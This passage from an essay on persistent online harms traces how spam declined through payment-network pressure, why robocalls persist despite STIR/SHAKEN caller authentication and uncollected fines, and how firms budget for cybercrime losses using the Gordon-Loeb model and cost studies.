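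*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) followed what happened when companies acted on this. Brand owners bought counterfeit goods to identify the seller's bank, then complained to Visa or MasterCard, whose rules allow them to fine a bank that processes illegal sales. The banks closed the sellers' accounts. On a forum for spam advertisers, one advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some sellers moved to other banks or began screening customers to keep out investigators, which lost them genuine orders. Others gave up, especially in counterfeit software, where one brand owner complained persistently.

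Spammers also lost SpamIt, a large programme that paid them commission for advertising pharmacies, when it closed in the autumn of 2010, and the Rustock botnet, which Microsoft shut down in March 2011. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) reports that spam's share of all email began to fall in 2012, after several years at 80% to 90%. The timing fits the pressure on payments, but several things changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, attacking the revenue of many sellers seems to have had a longer effect than attacking the servers of a few, as with McColo.

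### How much email is spam now

In 2025, two decades after Gates's promise, 44.99% of the world's email traffic was still spam, according to the security software company Kaspersky (2026). The figure comes from mail that the company's own products handle, which may not be typical. It is also a share, so it would fall if people sent more legitimate mail while the amount of spam stayed the same.

Much less is known about how much spam reaches inboxes. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, but outsiders can't check that figure, and a provider can't easily count spam that its filter misses and nobody reports. If the claim is right and Kaspersky's share applies to Gmail, about one message in 1,200 in a Gmail inbox is spam. With the better filter from the FTC's 2005 test, the share would be about one in 26.

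### Whether filtering solved the problem

There is a good case that spam was solved as far as unwanted advertising is concerned. People kept using email, and most people who use a large mail provider now see little of the kind of spam that caused the alarm. The marketing columnist Magill (2005) points out in *Still Waiting for That E-mail Avalanche* that the flood of legal advertising predicted by CAN-SPAM's opponents never came, and he credits profit-seeking companies with doing more against spam than legislators could. If the goal was to keep email usable, Gates's prediction that spam would be solved was wrong mainly about the date and the method.

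Spam that nobody reads still costs money. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) estimates that spam costs society about $100 for every dollar that spammers make. It puts the cost to American companies and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, including the time people spend deleting messages and what companies spend on servers and protection, while spammers take in about $200 million worldwide. (The working paper's abstract uses the word "profit", but the published estimate uses gross revenue, so the ratio to profit would be higher.) By the same measure, the paper calculates that car theft is only a third as wasteful. On Becker's reasoning, a society that can stop spammers cheaply should tolerate almost no spam, because spammers gain so little from the harm they do. The research on banks suggests that stopping them cheaply is sometimes possible.

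These costs are hard to see because they reach users indirectly, through advertising, subscription fees and the price of other goods. A mail provider also has more reason to protect its own customers than to stop a spammer from bothering everyone else's. Kanich and colleagues found much higher response rates to spam in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria than in the United States. They attributed most such differences to what users knew about spam and to the quality of their filters; weaker filters left people more exposed to the same senders.

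Filtering also favours large providers. A company that handles mail for a billion people can compare messages across all their accounts, and each user who reports spam helps protect the rest. Reiley and Rao say that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies. In 2005, the nine internet providers that the FTC questioned for *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) already controlled over 60% of the US market for consumer email accounts. They asked the agency to keep their methods secret so that spammers could not learn them. This secrecy is reasonable, but it also means that a business whose mail goes to spam folders may never find out why.

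Courts have given such senders little help. The marketing company e360 Insight sued Spamhaus in the United States for listing it as a spammer and won $11.7 million in 2006, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. By 2011 appeals had cut the award to $3. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, claiming that Gmail had sent its fundraising messages to spam folders for political reasons, and a federal court dismissed the case. These outcomes suggest that those who filter mail answer mainly to their own users, though neither shows that a provider or blocklist operator abused its position.

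Phishing, in which a sender poses as a bank, employer or other trusted party to steal money or passwords, is the strongest objection to calling the problem solved. In Pew's 2005 survey, 35% of email users had already received messages asking for personal financial information. Mark reports that the FTC was concerned that same year that spammers were increasingly switching to phishing and spyware. Graham's argument for filters depended on the sales pitch, which makes an advertisement look different from ordinary mail. A phishing message can look like any other invoice or password reminder, and may not even contain a link. In 2024, Americans reported to the FBI about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which fraudsters impersonate executives or suppliers to redirect payments. That is more than ten times the worldwide revenue that Reiley and Rao estimated for spammers and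 the sellers they advertised.

Large gains also make it harder for a filter to drive the sender out of business. The hypothetical mass mailer in the earlier example made $50 per success and needed one success for every 455,000 messages. A phisher with the same costs who steals $50,000 per success needs only one in 455 million. Even if a filter stops 99.9% of those messages, 455,000 still get through, and one victim among the recipients is enough. Real phishers who research their targets spend far more per message, but they also succeed more often. Card networks also have less power here, because a thief who tricks a company into making a bank transfer does not need to accept card payments.

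Phishing now closely fits the definition of an endemic harm. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry coalition against phishing, counts 3.8 million attacks in 2025 against 3.76 million in 2024 and calls the pace "high but steady". The number of separate phishing email campaigns APWG recorded fell by 45% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. But APWG says email systems were stopping users from forwarding phishing messages to it and similar organisations, so the fall is weak evidence that criminals ran fewer campaigns.

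## 2003 to 2026: Robocalls persist despite caller authentication

The Federal Trade Commission opened the National Do Not Call Registry in June 2003, six months before President Bush signed CAN-SPAM. Anyone in the United States can list a home or mobile number for free, and telemarketers then have 31 days to stop calling it. By the time enforcement began that October, people had listed more than 50 million numbers. In a Harris poll in early 2004, 92% of those who had signed up said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls.

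US law was already stricter about recorded sales calls than it would be about email. A 1991 law generally requires businesses to get a person's consent before playing a recorded advertisement to their home or mobile phone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The Do Not Call registry added protection against live sales calls, except from firms that already do business with the person or have their written consent. Advertising robocalls have therefore required consent for as long as Americans have complained about them. Legitimate telemarketers mostly obeyed, probably because the government could identify and fine them.

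### Cheap calls and false numbers

Internet telephony made calling cheap and callers hard to identify. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, compares past and current prices in its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the country cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded up to the next full minute. Wholesale calls to American mobile phones now cost less than a cent a minute from almost anywhere in the world, and some companies bill in six-second units. A million calls that people hang up on after six seconds can now cost less than $1,000, down from at least $250,000.

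Americans who reported losing money to phone scams in the first half of 2026 lost $3,973 on average, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026). At these call prices, that average loss would cover about four million calls.

An internet caller can also choose which number appears on the recipient's screen, which is known as spoofing. Scammers often show a local number, or that of a bank or government agency. Congress banned spoofing intended to defraud in the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. It could not ban every false number, because a doctor who calls from a personal phone may want to show the office's number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its own. The worst offenders could now ignore the registry because nobody knew who they were, the same weakness that had led the FTC to reject a do-not-email list.

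### How carriers sign calls

Congress responded with the TRACED Act (Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act), which became law on 30 December 2019. The act raised penalties, gave the FCC four years to act against intentional violations and let the agency fine robocallers without first warning them. It also led the FCC to require caller authentication, in which a carrier attaches a digital signature stating how sure it is that the caller may use the number shown. Large carriers had to adopt the American system, called STIR/SHAKEN, by June 2021 and most others by the end of 2023.

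The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes how a signed call travels:

1. The caller's phone company, known as the originating carrier, considers what it knows about the caller and chooses one of three levels of assurance, or attestations.
2. It puts the calling number, its own name and the attestation into a small block of data, signs the block with a secret key and sends it along with the request to connect the call.
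3. Any carriers in between pass the block on.
4. The recipient's carrier uses a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the number has not changed on the way.
5. That carrier's software weighs the attestation alongside other signs, such as a burst of calls from one number, and connects the call, labels it as likely spam or blocks it.

The three attestations are:

- A, or full: the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
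- B, or partial: the carrier knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- C, or gateway: the carrier vouches for neither, usually because the call came from another network, often abroad.

### What a signature proves

A valid A-level signature proves that an authorised carrier has vouched for the caller's right to use the number. If the carrier checked properly, the caller has that right, but the signature doesn't show the purpose of the call. A fraudster who rents a number can therefore qualify for an A, just as a phisher can register a domain and authenticate mail from it.

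Some carriers do not properly check whether callers have the right to use the numbers they display. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent voters a recorded message that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. He had paid someone $150 to make the recording with AI. The calls showed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them, yet the originating carrier, Lingo Telecom, gave them an A-level attestation. Lingo later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and to verify its customers' information more thoroughly.

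Fraudsters can also get an A-level signature without the carrier making a mistake about the number. They can use a SIM box, a device that holds many ordinary mobile SIM cards and places calls through them. The carrier treats each call as coming from one of its own subscribers, who has the right to the number. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), a summary of data from the call-analysis company Transaction Network Services (TNS), says that such tactics have made A-level signatures less trustworthy. TransNexus, which sells signing software, reported in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that the volume of signed robocalls was roughly steady at all three levels.

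The FCC's 2026 proposal would write the three levels into the agency's own rules and specify what a carrier must check before assigning each one. The agency currently relies on industry standards.

### Why most calls arrive unsigned

The signature travels only over networks that use internet technology. Many smaller carriers still run older circuits that cannot carry it, so one old link on the route can strip the signature from a properly signed call. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 30.1% of calls arrived with an A, 3.3% with a B and 8.3% with a C, while the other 58% had no signature. The Congressional Research Service puts the share of fully signed calls higher, at about 45%. TransNexus measures only calls between its customers and other carriers, which may explain part of the difference.

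According to TNS, 85% of the traffic exchanged between the largest carriers in 2025 was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. TNS (2025) also reported that signing between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25% in 2024 and said that robocallers were exploiting the old circuits. An earlier TNS report, summarised in GSMA's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN gap*, found that only 2% of unwanted robocalls came from the seven largest carriers in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier.

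In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus speculates that some carriers sign calls, as the rules require, and then deliberately route them over an old circuit so that nobody downstream can see who signed. This is a guess, but carriers do have an incentive to hide the signature because it identifies the carrier that let the call in.

Many carriers have not finished installing the system. In September 2021, three months after the first deadline, Public News Service (2021) reported that 17% of about 3,000 carriers had finished. Five years later, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that 4,853 of 11,467 had finished, or 42%. Even among the 34 largest or most significant companies, ten had installed it on only part of their networks and four had not installed it at all.

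Small carriers have understandable reasons for the delay. Replacing old equipment is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to other carriers' customers. Because of this externality, carriers spend less on authentication than would be best for phone users as a whole.

Calls from abroad are another gap in caller authentication. The FTC believes a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from overseas, although about 90% of all robocalls appear to start inside the United States. A foreign carrier may not sign its calls at all, and the American company that brings a call into the country usually knows only which carrier handed it over. The FCC says some American robocallers also route their calls through foreign internet phone companies, which makes them harder for US investigators to trace.

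### Fines that nobody pays

The TRACED Act allows large penalties. In 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but neither it nor the Justice Department collected any penalty for illegal robocalls that year. They had also collected none of the penalties imposed in 2023.

The FCC cannot sue to collect unpaid fines, so it has to refer them to the Justice Department, which often can't find the offender or has more urgent cases. The FCC referred nine robocall cases between 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two of them. The FCC referred a tenth case, Kramer's, in December 2024.

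Two judgments in 2024 apparently brought in no money that year. The Congressional Research Service says that the department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man who had made thousands of spoofed calls. But the FCC reported that nobody paid anything in 2024, which suggests that a court had ordered the payment and the money had not arrived. In the other case, the department settled with a phone company for $10 million, then suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

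In Becker's formula, a fine of any size adds almost nothing to the expected punishment if the offender never pays it. Kigerl found no effect of fines on spam, and one possible reason is that penalties went uncollected.

### Cutting carriers off

The FCC can act more effectively against phone companies than against callers. Every carrier must register in the Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how it prevents illegal calls. Other carriers must refuse traffic from any unlisted company, so a company that loses its listing can no longer send calls into the US network.

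To find the responsible company, an industry group asks the recipient's carrier which company passed it a suspicious call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Each company has 24 hours to answer. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies found in such traces, and later that month more than 1,200 others. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) puts the total for the year at 1,400. According to LEX 18's *Attorney General Russell Coleman fights back against scam calls*, the FCC has since ordered six more companies to fix their protections or lose access.

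These removals are meant to create a choke point like the three banks that handled payments for most spam-advertised goods. But a spammer needed weeks to replace a bank, while anyone can start a small internet phone company with rented servers and a virtual office. The industry group's traces in 2024 led to 714 companies, of which 275 had never appeared before, compared with 270 new companies in 2023. The originating company warned the caller or closed the account in 69% of completed traces in 2024, down from 84% the year before.

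In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says that some phone companies let scammers through "because it's profitable to look the other way." This is probably most true of small companies that specialise in automated calls. The FCC says that carriers in the middle of the route earn little from very short calls and discourage them because the calls take up capacity.

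The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, a bill before Congress, would set up a task force on unlawful robocalls. It would also direct federal agencies to identify the countries that send the most and to work more closely with foreign governments. The House version would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business, which would make it more expensive to replace a removed company. The bill has passed the Senate but still needs House approval, according to *How You Can Stop Illegal Robocalls*, a guide from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans that supports the bill.

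### How many robocalls there are

Most figures come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and sells protection services to companies and carriers, so it has a commercial interest in public concern about robocalls. It extrapolates from calls to its own users, who may have installed the app because they were getting so many robocalls. It also counts every automated call, including ones people want, such as appointment reminders.

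By this measure, robocall volume has hardly changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that Americans received between about 50 and 55 billion robocalls a year for five years, including 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The peak was 58.5 billion in 2019, the year the TRACED Act became law. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports that June's volume was 4.6% lower than a year earlier. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that July's was almost the same as a year earlier.

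| Billions of calls | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| Payment reminders | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Telemarketing and scams | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| All robocalls | 4.25 | 4.35 |

Nearly half of these calls were therefore unwanted. According to TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026* (2026), which uses YouMail's data, scams alone made up 24% of all robocalls in June and 27% in July, which amounts to more than a billion scam calls a month.

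The number of unwanted robocalls varies more than the total. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* (2025) reported an average of 2.14 billion unwanted calls a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The average fell back to about 2.1 billion in 2026. Total robocalls reached their lowest point for several years in October 2025, two months after the FCC's mass removals, but had risen by more than 15% by July 2026. The removals may have caused a temporary drop, much as spam fell and recovered after McColo went offline. But robocall volumes also fluctuate for other reasons, and many of the removed companies may have carried few calls.

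Authentication may have reduced spoofing more than it reduced robocalls. Between 2020 and 2024, complaints to the FCC about misleading caller identification fell by 46%, from 53,763 to 29,180, while complaints about calls to numbers on the registry fell by 21%. Robocallers switching from false numbers to rented ones could explain the difference, but people can't always tell that a number is false, and some may have stopped complaining.

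Some of the activity moved to text messages, which have no equivalent signature. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to another call-blocking company, Robokiller.

Despite these figures, the FCC called STIR/SHAKEN effective at authenticating caller identification when carriers implement it as designed, in a separate report in December 2025. Like the FTC's verdict on CAN-SPAM, this assessment does not cover whether people receive fewer unwanted messages. The Congressional Research Service credits authentication with an 11% fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but says its effect on the total is difficult to establish because call volumes vary so much.

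### Why calls are harder to filter than email

A phone company has to decide what to do with a call before the phone rings, using only the number, the signature if one survived, and the pattern of recent calls. It can't read the whole message first and score the words, as Graham's email filter did, because nobody has spoken yet.

Blocklists also work less well against robocalls than against spam email. A mail server can trust the IP address of the computer that connects to it, but a caller can fake a phone number, and blocking that number may cut off its real owner. Robocallers change numbers constantly. One loan campaign in June 2026 made more than 30 million calls from tens of thousands of numbers. YouMail tries to get around this by recognising the sound of a recording, whatever number it comes from, but this works only after some people have received the call. AI calls that imitate a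 real conversation could weaken this method because the audio can differ each time.

Phone companies have less freedom than email providers to block unwanted traffic, because they are common carriers and must generally connect lawful calls. Until 2017, the FCC did not let them block calls that appeared to come from numbers never used for outgoing calls, such as some bank helplines. It made such blocking compulsory in December 2025. Carriers must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency services. Blocking a genuine call does more harm than filtering a genuine email, because the recipient can find the email in a spam folder later but may have lost the chance to speak to the caller.

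### People stop answering

The people being called therefore do much of the filtering themselves. In a 2020 Pew survey, about eight in ten American adults said they generally did not answer calls from unknown numbers. The Kentucky attorney general's office now tells residents not to answer such calls, and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, gives similar advice in *Complaints about automated nuisance calls hit five-year high*. British complaints about automated calls rose from 1,374 in July 2026 to 3,684 in September. In the United States, The Blaze's *Spam texts and robocalls cost Americans billions* (2026) reported that the FCC published guides that September on how people can turn on the blocking tools in their phones.

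Ignoring calls protects people from scams but does little to discourage the callers, who lose almost nothing on a failed attempt. It does lower their success rate, and scammers appear to have compensated by taking more from each victim. The average reported loss to phone scams rose by nearly 8% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, even as unwanted calls declined. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, says some scammers now target people individually, and industry investigators say these scammers use personal details from data breaches and data brokers.

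Robocalls also hurt honest callers. The FCC acknowledges that people who suspect a robocall may miss appointment reminders, security alerts and other essential messages. Quilici lets unexpected calls go to voicemail unless the caller is in his contacts. He says that over ten years people have gone from trusting the number on the screen to a situation where "you can't trust anything." The AARP guide suggests saving the numbers of doctors and other regular callers, but this won't help when a hospital calls for the first time.

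## 2002 to 2026: Firms come to treat cybercrime as a cost to manage

A shop that takes card payments or a hospital that keeps patient records can't avoid attacks by disconnecting from its network, the way people can avoid robocalls by not answering the phone. Police rarely catch the people who break in. Since the early 2000s, lawmakers, regulators and card companies have focused on what victims do before and after an attack. Firms have learned to budget for the losses that remain.

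### New duties for victims

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state payroll database covering about 265,000 employees, who weren't told until weeks later. The state responded with the first breach-notification law, which took effect in July 2003. It requires businesses and agencies that lose unencrypted personal data, such as names with Social Security numbers, to tell the Californians affected. By 2018 every US state had a similar law. Notices let people watch their accounts for fraud, and firms have a reason to encrypt data because sending notices is expensive and embarrassing. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that the state laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. California's law did not require anyone to investigate a breach, though it let the police delay a notice that might harm an investigation.

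In December 2004 Visa, MasterCard and other card companies agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which binds by contract every business that accepts their cards. For example, a shop must encrypt card numbers that it sends over public networks, and it may not keep a card's security code once the bank has approved the payment. The card networks can penalize a shop that loses card data, and they collect the penalties through the shop's bank.

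The US government tried to improve firms' security through voluntary guidance. President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write it for power companies and other critical infrastructure, and NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. The framework sorts a firm's security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Responding can include contacting the police, but the framework doesn't cover what the police do next. In an abstract reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, Romanosky, by then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, questioned whether a voluntary framework would lead firms to adopt better security.

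The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued guidance on disclosing cyberattacks in 2011 and 2018, but few companies put a figure on the damage. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must also describe each year how they manage the risk. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang tried to use it against one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, by complaining to the SEC that the company had not disclosed the gang's attack.

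A regulator can find a breached company far more easily than it can find the intruder. Garland wrote that British governments had a similar reason for pressing car makers and householders to prevent crime.

### How much a firm should spend on security

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data, such as a customer list, if it cares only about average returns. They calculate the firm's expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the loss if it does. Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

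Suppose that the expected loss is $400,000 and that spending z dollars reduces it to

400,000 / (1 + 0.00005z)

The numbers are invented, but the curve belongs to one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb study. The first dollar prevents about $20 of expected loss. The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only one dollar of loss, which happens when

400,000 × 0.00005 / (1 + 0.00005z)² = 1

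The squared term must therefore equal 20, which makes z about $69,000. At that point the firm still expects to lose about $89,000. It knowingly accepts this loss because preventing more of it would cost more than it saved.

This calculation includes only the firm's own losses. A breach can also hurt customers whose identities are misused, banks that have to replace cards, and strangers who receive spam from the firm's hijacked computers. If these outsiders lose as much as the firm does, and its spending protects them equally well, the 400,000 in the condition becomes 800,000 and the best total spending is about $106,000. The table gives rounded figures in thousands of dollars.

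| Spending | Firm's remaining loss | Firm's total cost | Total cost including outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 20 | 200 | 220 | 420 |
| 69 | 89 | 159 | 248 |
| 106 | 63 | 170 | 233 |
| 200 | 36 | 236 | 273 |

Raising its spending from $69,000 to $106,000 would cost the firm about $11,000 more than it saved, but would spare outsiders about $26,000 in losses, for a net gain of about $15,000. The firm has no financial reason to spend the extra money unless a law, a contract or a lawsuit makes it pay for what outsiders lose. Those outside losses are an externality, and the firm spends $37,000 less because it doesn't bear them.

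Gordon and Loeb prove that for both families of curves, a firm's best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of its expected loss. Later work showed that relaxing one of their conditions can raise the limit to 100%. For one of the families, highly exposed data is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. In one of their examples, this happens once an attack has more than about a 70% chance of succeeding.

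The model excludes catastrophic losses and national assets, so nobody should use it to set the security budget of an electricity grid. It also assumes that a firm can make attacks less successful but not less frequent. That is realistic for a single firm, but a company following the model therefore treats the number of attackers as fixed, even though arrests could reduce it.

### What attacks cost firms

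Romanosky's 2016 study suggested that most firms had little reason to spend heavily on security. Using data on about 12,000 incidents, he put the typical cost at less than $200,000, roughly a firm's annual spending on IT security and 0.4% of its annual revenue. The trade publication CIO Dive compared this with the 1.3% of revenue that retailers lose to theft and other missing stock. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) cites an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud. In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

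The costs Romanosky counted include investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with legal action. He told eWeek that he could not measure damage to a firm's reputation. A customer's loss counts only if the firm ends up paying for it, so the 0.4% figure is a guide to what a breach is likely to cost a firm but a poor measure of the cost to society.

The worst incidents also cost far more than the typical one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the research company Cyentia studied 103 of the largest incidents since 2015 and found a median loss of $47 million, more than 200 times Romanosky's typical figure. Over a quarter cost more than $100 million. Losses this large are rare, but one could bankrupt a firm that had budgeted for a typical breach.

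Newer evidence suggests that the costs last longer than disclosures imply. Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, matched the US listed companies hit in 338 attacks with similar companies in the same industries and compared each pair's accounts from a year before the attack to a year after it. The attacked companies' spending and debts rose, their earnings fell, and these changes persisted. The companies told investors little of this in their disclosures about the attacks. Most of the attacks happened before the SEC's 2023 rule, though, so this finding mainly concerns the older guidance.

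Ransomware reduced earnings but did not lead to much new investment, whereas companies borrowed and invested in better systems after data breaches. The response to breaches is surprising at first, since customers bear much of the harm. Notification laws and lawsuits may have made companies pay for some of that harm, as their supporters intended, but the study does not test this explanation.

### Card fraud as a managed loss rate

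The card industry had accepted a steady rate of loss long before most other firms thought about cybercrime this way. A capable online business expected to lose about 0.3% of its turnover to card fraud, according to *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012). A shop could reduce these losses by rejecting more orders, but it would also turn away honest customers. If it earns £10 on a genuine £100 order and loses £90 on a fraudulent one, it should accept any order with less than a one-in-ten chance of fraud.

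Many shops are more cautious than that. In a survey by Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, shops turned down 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Cybersource sells fraud prevention, so its figure may be high. Even so, Anderson and colleagues estimate that the sales lost because shops or customers fear fraud cost several times as much as the fraud itself.

The loss from card fraud can fall on the bank, the shop or the cardholder. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. British banks routinely passed the cost of a disputed payment to the shop if the customer had not entered a PIN, as in nearly all online sales. Cardholders paid when their bank wrongly rejected a claim. British banks reported lower losses after 2008, and Anderson and colleagues suspect this was partly because the banks were shifting losses to shops and customers more vigorously. They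 also suggest that stronger consumer protection might make banks more profitable, because customers who trusted online banking would need fewer branches and cheques.

Better card security moved some fraud abroad. After Britain introduced cards with chips and PINs, criminals copied the cards' magnetic stripes and used the copies in countries where machines still accepted them. Fraud on British cards overseas was £93.9 million in 2010.

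*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton et al., 2019) reported that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. *Plus Ça Change* (2019), by the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton, who also co-wrote the first paper, gives the same trend for Britain, other European countries and the United States. Clayton told a conference that "we're winning!" He is right about the rate, which is what matters to a bank whose fees grow with the volume of payments. But the number of online, mail and phone frauds on British cards had also doubled, so many more customers had to dispute a payment they never made.

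### Defence costs and criminals' takings

In 2011 the British government published an estimate by Detica, a security consultancy, that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Companies supposedly bore £21 billion of this, mostly through espionage and stolen trade secrets. The Ministry of Defence asked Anderson and colleagues for a more careful estimate, and their 2012 study found "no obvious foundation" for the largest items.

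"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) estimated each crime separately, and separated what criminals earn from what everyone spends on defence. Tax and welfare fraud, much of which is now committed online, cost the average citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Newer crimes such as fake antivirus software earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen in total, but cost society at least ten times as much in defences and indirect losses.

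| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Criminals' takings from phishing consumers | 320 |
| Criminals' takings from unlicensed drugs sold online | 288 |
| Criminals' takings from fake antivirus software | 97 |
| Spending on antivirus software | 3,400 |
| Firms' other general defences | 10,000 |
| Users' costs of cleaning up infected computers | 10,000 |
| Spending on law enforcement | 400 |

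The two largest figures are little more than informed guesses, and the researchers refused to add up the columns of their table in case someone quoted the total without the caveats. They advised spending less on antivirus software and firewalls, and "an awful lot more" on catching and punishing offenders. They repeated this advice in an update seven years later. By then, Clayton said, police budgets had not changed, and criminals still did not expect to be caught. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the group's summary of the update on Light Blue Touchpaper, says that most cybercriminals "operate with impunity".

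High defence costs do not by themselves show that firms are wasting money. The firm in the earlier example spends $69,000 and still loses $89,000, but without the spending it would lose $400,000. Criminals' takings may be small because defences are good. Showing waste would require knowing how much criminals would take if firms spent less, and nobody has measured that.

The argument for more arrests has better support. In a University of Cambridge announcement of the 2012 findings, Ross Anderson said that a small number of gangs were behind many incidents. Arresting one gang protects everyone it would have attacked, while a company that buys antivirus software mainly protects itself. Cleaning up infected computers without an arrest achieves less, because the gang can buy more infected computers. Anderson and colleagues cite prices as low as $3 for infecting 1,000 computers in China and $130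 in the United States. But they don't estimate how much crime an extra arrest prevents, and the best evidence on spam, Kigerl's, shows only a correlation.

### Why national totals are unreliable

Estimates of total losses vary widely. In 2019, according to Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?*, one company put the annual worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $1 trillion and another predicted $6 trillion by 2021. Many such figures come from surveys, and two Microsoft researchers had already explained why surveys can produce very inaccurate estimates.

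Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), point out that a few victims suffer most of the losses. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each answer is multiplied by 200,000. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total, whether or not the claim is true. The FTC threw out two doubtful answers from its 2006 identity theft survey of about 5,000 people. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and tripled it.

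Mistakes in loss surveys don't cancel out, because a respondent can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero. Victims may also be more willing to take part. If half of them answer a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, they will be heavily overrepresented. Florêncio and Herley conclude that such estimates come mostly from the answers of a handful of people. True losses could still be large, since a survey of 1,000 people can also miss the few who lost the most.

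Official complaint figures avoid this kind of extrapolation, but they leave out victims who never complain. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), puts losses reported to the FBI in 2024 at more than $16 billion. The growth in some categories is still hard to dismiss. Reported losses from business email compromise rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018. Clayton expected them to fall once accountants got the fraud back under control, but by 2024 they had more than doubled from their 2018 level.

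The British government estimated on 3 December 2026, as it announced a ban on some ransom payments, that cyberattacks cost the country's organisations almost £15 billion a year. That is less than the £21 billion Detica estimated for companies alone fifteen years earlier, but the difference probably reflects Detica's methods more than any fall in crime. CNA reports that 43% of companies were affected in 2025. The United States has no better measure of the harm. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* calls the lack of reliable figures a "critical blind spot" in American policy, because officials cannot tell which efforts are working.

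### How much effort the police make

The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, about 45% of the 9.4 million offences covered by its main survey measure of crime. In its 2023 fraud strategy, the government acknowledged that fraud received less than 1% of police resources.

The two shares should not be equal, because a murder inquiry takes far more work than a disputed card payment, and British police can't easily arrest a fraudster in another country. The state also spends more on crimes that cause more distress. Using figures from the mid-2000s, Anderson and colleagues note that a typical robber stole £109 and a typical burglar £846, yet the justice system spent £2,601 on the robbery and £1,137 on the burglary. The robbery victim's distress, which officials valued at £3,048, helps explain the higher spending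 on robbery.

Fraud can also be distressing, especially for someone who loses their savings. Anderson and colleagues generally left distress out of their estimates because it is hard to measure, and companies leave it out of their accounts too. Police who rely on financial totals will therefore underestimate the harm to individuals. The researchers also say that inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers led some police forces to think the problem was too large and diffuse to tackle, although a few gangs were responsible for much of it.

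### Whether this is efficient

Firms can reasonably argue that they manage the risk well. The typical attack costs them little compared with other losses, card fraud has not grown faster than card payments, and stopping every attack would cost far more than it saved. Becker justified tolerating some crime in much the same way.

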